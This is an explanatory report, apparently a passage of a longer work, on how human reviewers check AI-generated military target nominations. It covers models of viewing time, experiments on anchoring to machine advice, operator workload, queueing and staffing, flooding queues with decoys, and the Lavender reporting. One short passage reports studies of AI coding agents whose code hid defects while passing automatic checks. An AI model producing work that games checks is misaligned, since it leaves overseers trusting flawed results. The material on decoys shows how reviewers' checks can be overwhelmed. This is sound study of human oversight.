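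An army that compared review times in its logs would have the same problem as the Israeli researchers. Reviewers spend longer on a nomination when they notice something odd, so long reviews will contain more rejections whether or not time helps. The army could copy the researchers' solution by timing each reviewer only on nominations that they approved without query, then comparing that pace with the share of planted errors they caught. A better method would be to assign minimum times to folders at random during exercises and have someone else review each folder again. The formula for two looks would then give a rough estimate of how many errors get through at each minimum.

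## Experiments that slow people down before they accept machine advice

Unlike the doctors in the colonoscopy trials, who inspected the intestine without knowing what they would find, a target reviewer starts from the software's answer, because every folder in the queue contains a proposed target. Since 2019 several research groups have tested ways to slow people down when they receive advice from a computer. Most of their subjects were members of the public who judged meals, school results or invented illnesses online. A simple model of how accuracy grows with time helps to explain the results.

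### Accuracy and viewing time

Suppose a reviewer takes in a folder as a series of independent pieces of evidence, each pointing slightly towards "wrong" or "sound" but with some random error. After n pieces, the gap between the average totals for wrong and sound nominations is n times as wide as after one. The spread of the totals is only √n times as wide, because the random errors partly cancel. The ratio of the gap to the spread, d', is therefore √n times as large.

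If a reviewer takes in evidence at a steady rate, d' after t seconds is k√t, where k depends on the reviewer and on how informative the folder is, so quadrupling the time doubles d'. The table assumes a reviewer with a neutral criterion who reaches a d' of 1 in five seconds.

| Viewing time | d' | Wrong nominations stopped, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1 | 69 |
| 20 seconds | 2 | 84 |
| 45 seconds | 3 | 93 |
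| 80 seconds | 4 | 98 |

The first 15 extra seconds stop 15 more wrong nominations in every 100. The next 60 stop only 14 more.

The formula holds only until the reader has taken in everything in the folder. The limit may come sooner, because repeated glances at one photograph share its blur, angle and shadows. If the errors in any two glances have a correlation of ρ, sensitivity after n glances is

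d'ₙ = d'₁ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)),

which can never exceed d'₁/√ρ. With a d' of 1 from one glance and a correlation of 0.25, sixteen glances give a d' of 1.84, where independent ones would give 4. No number of glances would take it past 2.

A doctored photograph or a good decoy is a worse case. An inflatable tank that looks real from above gives the reviewer the same evidence as a real tank, so k is zero and d' stays at zero whether the review lasts five seconds or five minutes. Crews usually hide real tanks, so the decoy may look more like a tank than a real one does, and a longer look would then make the reviewer surer of the wrong answer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists how detectable an error is separately from the overseer's ability to detect it, and the distinction matters here because even a skilled reviewer could not identify such a decoy from the image.

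Extra time helps against deception only if the reviewer can use it to examine a source other than the photograph, such as a thermal image that shows a cold engine. When two sources are independent, their sensitivities (d') combine as √(d'₁² + d'₂²). A photograph with a d' of 0 and a thermal image with a d' of 1.5 therefore have a combined d' of 1.5, all of it from the thermal image.

### Overruling an answer already on the screen

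The software's proposal is also evidence, and it arrives before the reviewer has any of their own. Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, model how people combine the two:

odds = (own evidence)^α × (machine's answer)^β × (prior odds)^γ

For a perfectly rational person, all three exponents equal 1. Anchoring on the machine's answer raises its exponent, β, above 1. Suppose the machine's answer is worth odds of 9 to 1 that a nomination is sound, the reviewer's own evidence is worth 20 to 1 that it is wrong, and the prior odds are even. A rational reviewer rejects the nomination. With a β of 1.5, the machine's answer counts as 27 to 1, and the reviewer approves. On average, the logarithm of the odds from the reviewer's own evidence grows in proportion to time, so a reviewer with this β needs 50% more time than a rational one before overruling the software.

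The researchers tested whether more time makes people less anchored to a computer's prediction by asking 47 people to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. Each case listed ten facts about a student, such as absences and past failures, along with the computer's prediction. The researchers told people the computer was 85% accurate, but secretly reversed its answer in eight of the 36 cases. People had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case and could not move on early. They disagreed with the reversed answers 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

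Those figures allow a rough check of the square-root rule. People disagreed with answers that had not been reversed about 10% of the time at every duration. If those disagreements count as false alarms, d' is 1.2 at 10 seconds and 1.7 at 25 seconds, compared with the 1.9 the rule predicts at 25 seconds. The match is encouraging, but each duration had only 94 judgements of reversed answers. About a quarter of the unreversed answers were also wrong, so some of the disagreements may have been correct.

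This design resembles a minimum review time, but the time limit seems to have been a maximum as well. People may have done badly at 10 seconds because they ran out of time. If so, the result would show that rushing people does harm, but not whether a locked button helps someone who is ready to decide.

In a second experiment, with 479 people, the researchers allowed 25 seconds for a case when the computer's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Overall accuracy was 61.0%, compared with 61.5% for people who had about 18 seconds for every case and 61.9% for people who had 25 seconds and worked without the computer. Some people also saw whether the computer's confidence was low or high. When its confidence was low and its answer was wrong, they got 43.8% of cases right, compared with 37.5% for people who had the extra time but weren't shown the confidence level. People who never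 saw the computer's answer got 61.8% of the same cases right.

Giving people more time for low-confidence predictions made them agree less often with the confident ones, perhaps because they saw long intervals only with weak predictions and concluded that the computer was poor. In targeting, this rule would have a more serious defect, because a convincing decoy produces a confident detection. Reviewers would have the least time, and the least encouragement to check another source, when an enemy had tried hardest to deceive the software.

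### Making people wait for the answer

Software can delay showing its answer instead of making people wait after they see it. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Barber, Karahalios and colleagues (2019) slowed an algorithm that advised people on simple visual recognition tasks. With the slower algorithm, people followed good advice more and bad advice somewhat less. Park's master's thesis on this research, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (2020), reports that interviewees had often spent the wait thinking about the task and comparing their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

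That would be a gain in sensitivity, but other experiments suggest that delay changes how much people trust the machine whether or not it is right. Across seven studies with 1,928 people, *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) found that people judged slow predictions from algorithms to be less accurate and relied on them less, while slow predictions from humans had the opposite effect. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) explains that people take slowness as a sign of effort in both cases, but they think prediction is easy for a computer, so they don't take its effort as a sign of accuracy.

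Delays seem to work differently with chatbots. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports that delay changed how people rated answers from the same model, but not how mentally demanding they found the work. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better*, which apparently describes the same experiment, gives a sample of 240. People who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the chatbot more favourably than people who waited 2 seconds, even when the content was identical. Some people lost patience at 20 seconds, and one wondered whether the internet connection had failed.

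The chatbot result is a reason to be careful about what a target reviewer's screen shows during a delay. A message that the software is "analysing" might make a wrong nomination seem more carefully considered, which a plain countdown on a locked button would not do.

The best-known test of delay is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021). Participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI gave advice, but picked the wrong ingredient to remove a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the advice at once, with an explanation. Others had to wait 30 seconds for it, click a button to see it, or answer first and then revise.

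The analysis covered 199 people. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice at once followed it and removed the wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those who faced an obstacle. The three obstacles did not differ reliably, but fewer than 50 people seem to have tried each one, too few to detect a modest difference. People rated the systems with obstacles as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Those who trusted and liked a system more tended to perform worse with it.

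Overall accuracy did not improve. People chose the right ingredient to remove 56% of the time without an obstacle and 57% with one, so they must have lost most of their gains on bad advice by rejecting more sound advice. The averages imply that they rejected about 33% of the sound advice with an obstacle and 28% without. Sensitivity (d') rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, and the criterion for objecting (c) fell from about 0.5 to 0.2. These rough estimates suggest that the obstacles mostly made people readier to object. That would still be useful in target review, where accepting bad advice is worse than rejecting sound advice.

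No obstacle fully undid the harm from seeing a wrong answer. When the AI was wrong, people working without it found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% for people who met an obstacle and 8% for those who saw the advice at once.

### Judging against a clock

Speeding people up should have the opposite effect to slowing them down. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested this with logic puzzles in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens according to rules on the screen. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Half of the groups worked with two clocks, one for the whole session and one that turned orange and then red as a recommended 60 seconds ran out, though they could keep working after that.

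The table shows the main experiment, with 316 people in all. Bad advice here means a wrong or second-best medicine.

| | Followed bad advice, no clocks | Time per puzzle, no clocks | Followed bad advice, clocks | Time per puzzle, clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the advice first | 41% | 76 seconds | 59% | 41 seconds |
| Answered first, then saw the advice | 36% | 79 seconds | 44% | 55 seconds |

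When people were not timed, it made no reliable difference whether they answered before or after seeing the advice. When they were timed, answering first reduced how often they followed bad advice by 15 points and took 14 seconds longer. Almost none of this was visible in overall scores. People who saw the advice first scored 0.77 out of 1 when they were not timed and 0.74 when they were, while the scores of people without advice fell from 0.66 to 0.51.

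In an earlier experiment, the researchers switched the clocks on and off for the same 159 people. Those who began without clocks and then worked against them slowed down less in their next session without clocks. They had learned to do the puzzles quickly and kept doing so. If target reviewers behave the same way, and a force suspends a minimum review time during the opening days of a war, its reviewers may not return to their old habits when it restores the rule.

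The people who followed bad advice most in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. On hard puzzles under time pressure, answering before seeing the advice raised their accuracy from 55% to 70% but did not help the others. The researchers suggest fitting the procedure to the person, which software could do after testing them with a few planted errors.

Making people answer before they see advice may work less well over time. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) found that people who saw an algorithm's risk assessment after every first judgement learned to imitate the algorithm even in those first judgements. The imitation was weaker when the algorithm advised them in only about a third of cases. But giving advice only some of the time can also cause problems. Swaroop and colleagues found that people working without a timer followed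 bad advice more often when they saw advice before answering on only some of the puzzles.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

Users of AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, now do a job similar to target review, approving one request after another. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. They want developers to add deliberate points of friction and employers to rotate the people who oversee agents. It is a position paper and does not test whether friction works.

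In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks, or code that visibly failed. People readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects and felt highly confident after running only generic checks or misreading the evidence of a fault. In earlier interviews, one user said of the agent, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

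More review time can help only if the record contains something to find. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents with no human reviewer. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A human with time to read might have caught some of these errors. In the other 28%, rereading the record would not have helped. These percentages are approximate because a language model did the annotation and rated its own confidence as high for only 38 runs.

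A very short review is a fairly good sign that nobody read the material. Swaroop and colleagues discarded people who answered three or more puzzles in under three seconds each. They also report that people who followed bad advice more often were faster on average, but the correlations they print (−0.04 and −0.02) are far too small to be reliable in samples of about 140, and may be regression slopes. Long reviews are harder to interpret. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study of clinical records by Levy and colleagues, in which people spent longer on cases with wrong advice and still made more mistakes on them. Some of the users Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed watched videos or did something else while the agent worked. A log of review times can therefore help an army find approvals that were too quick to be genuine reviews, but it can't show that the slower reviews were careful.

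### Choosing a delay for target review

The experiments support some delays better than others:

| Arrangement | Effect | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| Blank wait before the machine's answer appears | One of three obstacles that together cut the following of wrong advice from 64% to 48% (Buçinca and colleagues) | 30 seconds |
| Wait with the answer already in view | Disagreement with wrong answers rose from 48% at 10 seconds to 67% at 25 (Rastogi and colleagues) | 15 seconds |
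| Own judgement first, under time pressure | The following of bad advice fell from 59% to 44% (Swaroop and colleagues) | 14 seconds |

None of these three groups required people to do a specific check during the wait, such as opening a second image. The square-root model predicts that this would work better than a blank wait because it brings in new evidence.

In the table's first and last rows, people had time to think before the machine's answer could influence them. A lock on the approve button is more like the middle row, since the reviewer already knows the software's answer. To get a real first judgement, reviewers would have to see the imagery without the software's label, mixed with images of ordinary places, and say what is there before the screen reveals the nomination. This would suit a question of identity, such as whether a building is a barracks, but not a judgement of whether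 the expected harm to civilians is excessive, because that depends on the proposed attack.

The size of the gains may not carry over either. Between a quarter and two-fifths of the advice in these experiments was bad. Like baggage screeners who rarely see a threat, a reviewer whose software errs one time in fifty would probably object less often than these volunteers did, however long the delay. The volunteers also risked only a small bonus and had no commander waiting for their decision.

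Evidence from military settings is thin. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, describe a submarine sailor who must review a stream of computer-security alerts, and propose that the software handle more of them alone when the sailor is busy. It would still send the sailor some alerts, to prevent approval by habit. They present no data and call their central claim a hypothesis. They also cite evidence that the length of a machine's explanation predicts how long people take to review it. A minimum review time could therefore rise with the length of the target folder, so that a reviewer with ten pages and two videos would have to wait longer than one with a single photograph.

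None of the studies by Buçinca, Rastogi, Swaroop and their colleagues used soldiers or target folders, or tested an approve button that stays locked for a set time but lets people take longer. The case for a minimum review time in targeting is therefore an argument by analogy. The effect on pace is easier to estimate. If reviewers slowed down as much as the puzzle-solvers who, under time pressure, answered before seeing the machine's advice, each would get through about a quarter fewer nominations an hour, and a force would need about a third more reviewers to keep its pace.

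## Missile, drone and radar crews and how many tasks one person can handle

The number of extra reviewers a force would need depends on how much work one person can handle before delays and mistakes build up. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied this in people who supervise several missiles, drones or aircraft at once.

### Supervising several missiles or drones

A controller can redirect the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile in flight, whereas earlier versions could only fly to the target set before launch. In *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, Cummings (2004) tested a simulation of the controller's job on 42 Navy personnel. One screen showed a map of missiles and targets, and the other showed which missiles could still reach which targets, along with a chat box. As the number of missiles rose, workload rose and performance fell. *Automation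 Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reports a limit of up to twelve missiles for one person, citing a 2007 paper by Cummings and Guerlain.

Many of the Navy participants answered chat messages while a missile urgently needed a new target, although their trainers had repeatedly told them that chat mattered least. Cummings classed people as distracted if they were still answering a message ten seconds after an alert to redirect a missile. They scored lower overall, but the correlation was modest (−0.29), and she looked for it only after noticing the behaviour. She also cites an experiment in which software reduced the disruption by holding messages until people had finished an important step. Targeting software could do the same with routine messages while a reviewer has a folder open.

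Twelve is the highest number in the studies that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reviewed. They divide the control of a drone into keeping it stable, navigating it and managing its mission. The fewer of these jobs the software leaves to the person, the more vehicles one person can handle:

| What the person did | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|
| Navigated a small drone and operated its sensors | 1, or perhaps 2 with reliable automation |
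| Supervised armed drones attacking air defences | About 5 |
| Set goals for munitions that would coordinate among themselves | Up to 8, assuming capabilities that did not yet exist |
| Redirected Tomahawk missiles | Up to 12 |

The definition of "control" also differs between studies, so the numbers are hard to compare. A target reviewer manages only the mission, like the Tomahawk controller, but may not be able to handle twelve folders at once, because each folder needs one careful judgement rather than the occasional attention that a missile in flight needs.

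A simple estimate of how many vehicles one person can handle compares the time a vehicle can manage alone with the time it then needs from its operator. If a drone can fly for nine minutes without attention and then needs one minute, one person can in theory look after ten. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell found that this limit could change significantly once they allowed for waiting. MIT course slides on the paper distinguish the time a drone waits while the operator deals with other drones from the time the operator takes to respond to a new situation. Target nominations also wait while a reviewer is busy, which the simple estimate leaves out.

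The number of tasks one person can handle also depends on whether the software waits for approval or acts unless the person objects in time. In experiments by Ruff and colleagues with up to four drones, people performed better and understood the situation better when the software needed their approval. But Cummings, Bruni and colleagues warn that approving every action creates many tasks, and that performance under this arrangement can fall sharply as workload rises.

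During the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system fired unless its crew objected. It shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Crews had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's decision, and they relied on confusing, often incorrect displays that they had not been properly trained to use. Any limit on how long a target nomination may wait needs a rule for what happens when the time runs out. If the rule let the nomination go ahead, the reviewer would be in much the same position as the Patriot crews.

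Requiring approval does not prevent automation bias either. Dunlap and colleagues tested people who supervised four to eight armed drones and could accept, reject or replace the drones' proposed plans. Participants became used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and they attacked more non-targets at higher levels of automation.

### Two hours at a radar screen

More items on a screen can also make it harder to stay attentive. In *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*, Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone (1977) tested this for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They asked 48 male students to watch a simulated radar screen showing 4, 8 or 16 aircraft for two hours. About every three minutes, the altitude beside one aircraft changed to 999, representing a fault the computer had missed. The students had up to a minute to report it.

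The students took an average of 2.5 seconds to respond to a fault with 4 aircraft, 3.7 seconds with 8 and 7.6 seconds with 16. Only the 16-aircraft group slowed down reliably over the two hours, mainly because their longest delays grew longer. Their quickest responses stayed about as quick, which suggests that their attention lapsed now and then. Across all three groups, the students missed only one of 1,920 faults.

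*A Comparison of the Vigilance Performance of Men and Women* (Thackray, Touchstone and Bailey, 1978) repeated the 16-aircraft test with 26 men and 26 women. Men and women slowed to the same extent, and together they missed three of 2,080 faults. This time even the quickest responses slowed a little.

The low number of misses fits earlier evidence that people seldom miss signals that stay in view, which the brief jumps of Mackworth's clock did not. But 999 is an unmistakable signal, so these tests measured attention and hardly tested judgement. Response times might also have risen further on a more crowded screen. Thackray and colleagues cite an experiment with 32 symbols and infrequent signals in which the average delay rose from 8 to 22 seconds in 100 minutes. Such a delay would matter more to someone watching live video than to someone reading a folder.

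Having too little to do can also slow people down. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 volunteers supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. Each time it changed the aircraft's course, speed, altitude or flaps, they had to decide whether the change followed a rule. They responded more slowly after longer gaps between changes, which ranged from 8 to 92 seconds. The small sample limits this evidence, but it adds to the concern about queue limits that leave reviewers idle.

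### Finding mines after a night without sleep

Military crews often work without enough sleep, a condition missing from the experiments on rested students. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), 36 trained US military personnel searched sonar images of the seabed for objects such as mines during about 24 hours without sleep. In most sessions, software circled possible threats, and the operator accepted or rejected each one. The software missed some threats and circled some harmless objects, at rates similar to those of equipment in service.

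Everyone worked one daytime session without the software and three sessions with it. One of these three was in the daytime, one after midnight and one at seven the next morning. The table gives the averages for the sessions with the software:

| | Daytime | After midnight | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets found | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Correct suggestions not accepted | 22% | 17% | 19% |
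| Time to finish | 103 minutes | 84 minutes | 73 minutes |
| Confidence when wrongly reporting a threat (1 to 5) | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Trust in the software (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

Operators found as many targets when tired as when rested, took less time, and were no more likely to accept the software's mistakes. Their calculated sensitivity (d') in telling wrong suggestions from correct ones was roughly 1.4 in the daytime and 1.6 the next morning. But nobody searched without the software at night, so the study cannot show whether the software protected them from the effects of lost sleep. Smith and colleagues doubt that it did, because operators in their earlier experiment kept up their performance overnight without it. They think training and practice explain the result better. The night sessions came last for everyone, so practice may have hidden some loss. With only five main targets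 per session, a fall of a few percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

The rise in misplaced confidence is more worrying for target review. Reporting a harmless object as a threat is the same kind of mistake as approving a wrong nomination. The next morning, operators were surer of these mistakes than when rested, but no surer of their correct reports. Reviewers ask for more information when in doubt, so a tired reviewer who feels less doubt may ask less often, even if their accuracy in straightforward cases has not changed. This is a reason to limit shifts even where detection tests show no loss.

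### Whether there is a limit at 70 percent

For someone who handles a stream of separate tasks, utilisation is a more useful measure of load than the number of items on a screen. Utilisation is the share of working time spent on tasks. It equals the number of tasks that arrive per hour multiplied by the average number of hours each one takes. Human-factors researchers often put the safe limit at about 70 percent.

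Lee, Kolling and Lewis (2011), in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization*, trace the 70 percent figure to a 1978 study by Schmidt, who modelled an air traffic controller as a server with a queue of tasks. In the model, the average delay rose quickly as the controller's utilisation went from 65 to 75 percent. Cummings and Guerlain later found that people redirecting cruise missiles performed significantly worse above 70 percent utilisation, and Cummings and other colleagues found a similar effect in a 2010 study of people using planning software to control several drones. Lee and colleagues call the finding robust. However, Schmidt's result concerned delay rather than performance, and Cummings led both performance studies.

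Lee and colleagues' own experiment does not show a threshold. After five minutes of training, 28 students with no experience of air traffic control set the speeds of incoming aircraft to prevent collisions. Each decision took about 15 seconds. They worked for 75 seconds to four minutes at a time, with breaks of 7.5 to 30 seconds, and were busy about 90 percent of the time overall. The researchers restarted the utilisation calculation at the start of each break, so utilisation was low just after the break and rose as the student worked.

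Errors rose steadily with utilisation. The fitted chance of error was 28 percent at 33 percent utilisation, 33 percent at 70 percent and 36 percent at 90 percent, with no jump at 70 percent. But every student had the same overall workload, so the experiment could not show whether people who are busy 90 percent of the time make more errors than those who are busy 70 percent of the time. High utilisation also always came at the end of a stretch of work, so the rise could reflect time since the last break.

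The errors did not build up from one stretch to the next, and having many short breaks rather than fewer long ones made no reliable difference. This slightly supports using very short breaks, but no session lasted more than 20 minutes. On this evidence, 70 percent is a sensible allowance for planning, though reviewers probably do not suddenly fail above it.

### Queues and the pressure to decide faster

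The delay that Schmidt described appears in the simplest model of a queue. Suppose nominations reach one reviewer at random times and take S minutes each on average, with some much quicker and others much slower. If u is utilisation, the average wait before a review begins is

wait = S × u / (1 − u).

The wait grows faster as utilisation rises, with no sudden change at 70 percent. It is 1.9 review times at 65 percent utilisation, 3 at 75 percent and 5.7 at 85 percent. The table applies the formula to a reviewer who takes ten minutes per nomination and to one who takes five.

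| Nominations an hour | Average review | Utilisation | Average wait | Chance of waiting over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 10 minutes | 0.70 | 23 minutes | 12% |
| 5.4 | 10 minutes | 0.90 | 90 minutes | 49% |
| 5.4 | 5 minutes | 0.45 | 4 minutes | Under 0.1% |

Adding slightly more than one nomination an hour makes the wait roughly four times as long. A commander whose targets may move within the hour would then lose many of them, and could solve the problem immediately by having the reviewer work twice as fast.

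If the reviewer is still learning from the folder after ten minutes, the faster pace reduces accuracy. Under the square-root rule, a reviewer with a d' of 2 after ten minutes has a d' of 1.4 after five, and misses 24 of every 100 wrong nominations instead of 16. The commander can see the queue shrink but may never learn about the extra misses, which creates pressure to shorten reviews even if nobody intends to lower the standard.

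The formula assumes that review times vary widely. If every review took exactly ten minutes, the average wait at 0.90 would be 45 minutes instead of 90. A few very long reviews increase the average wait, so passing difficult folders to a separate team may help.

A minimum review time would add less delay than a commander might expect, because waits are shorter when each task is short. Suppose a reviewer receives 54 nominations an hour and spends 20 seconds on each, and so is busy 30% of the time. If a rule made every review last exactly one minute, the reviewer would be busy 90% of the time and the average wait would rise to four and a half minutes. A one-minute minimum would hardly affect a reviewer who already took ten minutes on average.

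Sharing a queue cuts the wait much more. If ten reviewers took the next folder from a common queue, the average wait would be about 40 seconds at a utilisation of 0.70 and about seven minutes at 0.90, according to the standard formula for shared queues (Erlang C). With separate queues, the waits would be 23 and 90 minutes. This works only if every reviewer is qualified to judge every folder, which may not be true of specialists who know one district or one kind of target. Because a large shared team has short delays at either utilisation, the reason to stay near 0.70 is that overwork may harm judgement.

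### How many reviewers a thousand nominations need

The same quantities give the number of reviewers needed each day:

reviewers = (nominations × hours per review) / (hours per shift × utilisation).

Reviewing a thousand nominations a day at ten minutes each takes 167 hours. On an eight-hour shift at a utilisation of 0.70, a person reviews for 5.6 hours, so the force needs about 30 people a day, or ten on each of three shifts. If each person works five days a week, it needs 42 people in total. The remaining 2.4 hours of each shift have to cover breaks, messages, handovers and gaps between nominations.

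| Assumption | Reviewers needed a day |
|---|---|
| Ten minutes per review, utilisation 0.70 | 30 |
| Ten minutes per review, utilisation 0.90 | 24 |
| A second person reviews every nomination independently | 60 |
| Five minutes per review, utilisation 0.70 | 15 |
| Twenty seconds per review, utilisation 0.70 | 1 |

The last row shows how much labour an army can save by cutting review time. Outsiders can also use it to roughly check official claims. If five reviewers each work an eight-hour shift and together process a thousand nominations a day, each nomination can get at most 2.4 minutes of one person's time, even if no one takes a break.

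Nominations are unlikely to arrive evenly. If half of the thousand came during one eight-hour shift, that shift would need 15 reviewers instead of 10. A force that staffed for the daily average would have too few reviewers during the busiest hours, when decisions are probably also the most urgent.

### Holding work back from a busy reviewer

Software could also control when the next nomination reaches a reviewer. Ketan Savla and Emilio Frazzoli modelled an operator whose speed depends on how busy they have recently been. In their model, a good rule is to hold each new task until the operator's recent load has fallen below a threshold. This queue limit adjusts to the person and would need a reliable record of when each task begins and ends. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a method for designing drone control that represents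 the operator's work as separate tasks, so that designers can track workload along with progress.

Vaibhav Srivastava and colleagues studied how an operator should divide time among waiting tasks when accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the operator spends more time on a task. Giving every task a brief glance can then be the worst choice, because no task gets enough time for accuracy to rise much. It may be better to do some tasks properly and skip others.

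Skipping a nomination is safe only if the force does not attack it. Suppose a reviewer whose d' is 2 after ten minutes on a nomination receives 12 nominations an hour, a tenth of them wrong. By spending five minutes on each, the reviewer would approve about 85 targets in ten hours, about three of them wrong. By spending ten minutes on half of them and holding the rest, the reviewer would approve about 46, about one of them wrong. If the force attacked the held nominations without review, it would attack about six more wrong targets.

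These models need measurements of how the operator's accuracy changes with time and workload, and nobody seems to have published any for target reviewers. Until an army measures this, any threshold in the software would be a guess.

### Flooding the queue with decoys

An enemy can use up review time with decoys even if the reviewer correctly rejects every one. The reviewer described earlier receives 4.2 nominations an hour and can handle 6. If decoys on the ground lead the software to propose 1.2 more an hour, utilisation rises from 0.70 to 0.90 and the average wait from 23 to 90 minutes. With 1.8 more, the reviewer has no spare time and the queue keeps growing. Real targets may move while they wait for review.

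A reviewer who speeds up to keep pace with decoys will also miss more wrong nominations. If decoys tripled the flow to 12.6 nominations an hour, the reviewer could keep utilisation at 0.70 only by cutting each review to three minutes and twenty seconds. Under the square-root rule, d' would fall from 2 to about 1.2, and the reviewer would stop 72 of every 100 wrong nominations instead of 84. Decoys meant to protect enemy forces would also put civilians at greater risk, because reviewers would have less time to notice that the software had mistaken a house for a command post.

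The force's own software can cause the same overload. If its operators lower the confidence level at which it proposes a target, it will find more real targets but also make more mistakes, and reviewers need time to check both.

A queue limit would stop a flood of nominations from shortening reviews, but it would leave real targets unreviewed. Letting urgent nominations go first would help until the enemy learned which features made a decoy look urgent. Once reviewers had recognised a type of decoy, they could reject similar ones as a group, which would save time with little danger to civilians. Approving similar nominations as a group would save just as much time, but one mistaken judgement could lead to many wrong strikes.

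## Israel's Lavender list and the twenty-second check

In late 2023, according to officers who took part, the Israeli army approved tens of thousands of nominations as a group. The main source is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, published that April with the magazine's partner site, Local Call. It describes Lavender, software that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. One officer told Abraham that he spent about twenty seconds on each person before authorising an attack. This one officer's estimate of his own work has become the most quoted figure in the debate about software and targeting.

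### What six officers described

Abraham interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. They said Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas's military wing and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for the same characteristics in data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of characteristics a machine of this kind could use, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and people above a threshold became potential targets.

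In earlier wars, an officer who wanted to kill someone at home had to cross-check evidence that the person was a senior militant, find out where he lived and establish when he was there. Officers could manage this for a few dozen commanders. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever his rank, and the old procedure was too slow for that many targets.

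About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and judged about 90 percent of them to be correctly identified. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the raw intelligence or why the software had marked someone. For junior militants, the only remaining check was whether the target was a man. The army assumed the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said it did not take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's. He did dozens of these checks a day and felt he had "zero added value as a human".

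The claims do not all have the same number of witnesses behind them:

| Claim | Who made it | The military's position |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four of the six officers | No such kill list existed |
| Each target took about 20 seconds | B. alone, about his own work | An analyst must examine each target independently (no time given) |
| The only check on junior targets was that they were male | Several officers, including B. | The analyst must verify that the target is lawful |
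| Officers could adopt the list without reading the raw intelligence | Several officers | Nobody may rely on Lavender alone to identify a target |
| The army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target | Two officers | Commanders assess each strike individually |

The officers' accounts also disagree about timing. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two, about when the army reportedly approved the list. Another said the army added everyone on the list to its tracking software a few weeks later, around the time of the ground invasion. The officers may have misremembered dates from a chaotic month. Nobody has established how many of the 37,000 went through a check like B.'s, or how many the air force attacked.

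### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants whom the army may attack. It denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It also denied having a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes, and said that most of its munitions were precision-guided. It added that Hamas places its fighters and weapons inside homes, hospitals and schools, a point with which the six officers agreed to some degree.

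A longer account from the IDF (2024), updated in October 2026, sets out the procedure. A trained analyst identifies the target under binding rules, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then hears from other specialists and decides whether to strike. The procedure requires a separate assessment of expected military advantage and civilian harm before each strike, so commanders may not approve attacks by category. Lavender organises intelligence that analysts have already gathered and assessed. The military argues that this reduces mistakes because the analyst sees more of the relevant material.

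In its reply, the IDF denies that software selects targets on its own, but the officers did not say that it does. They said that people approved the targets and hardly looked at them. On other points both sides could be right, since the military describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. But they contradict each other on whether the army ever authorised officers to treat the list as enough. The order itself or the review logs would settle that.

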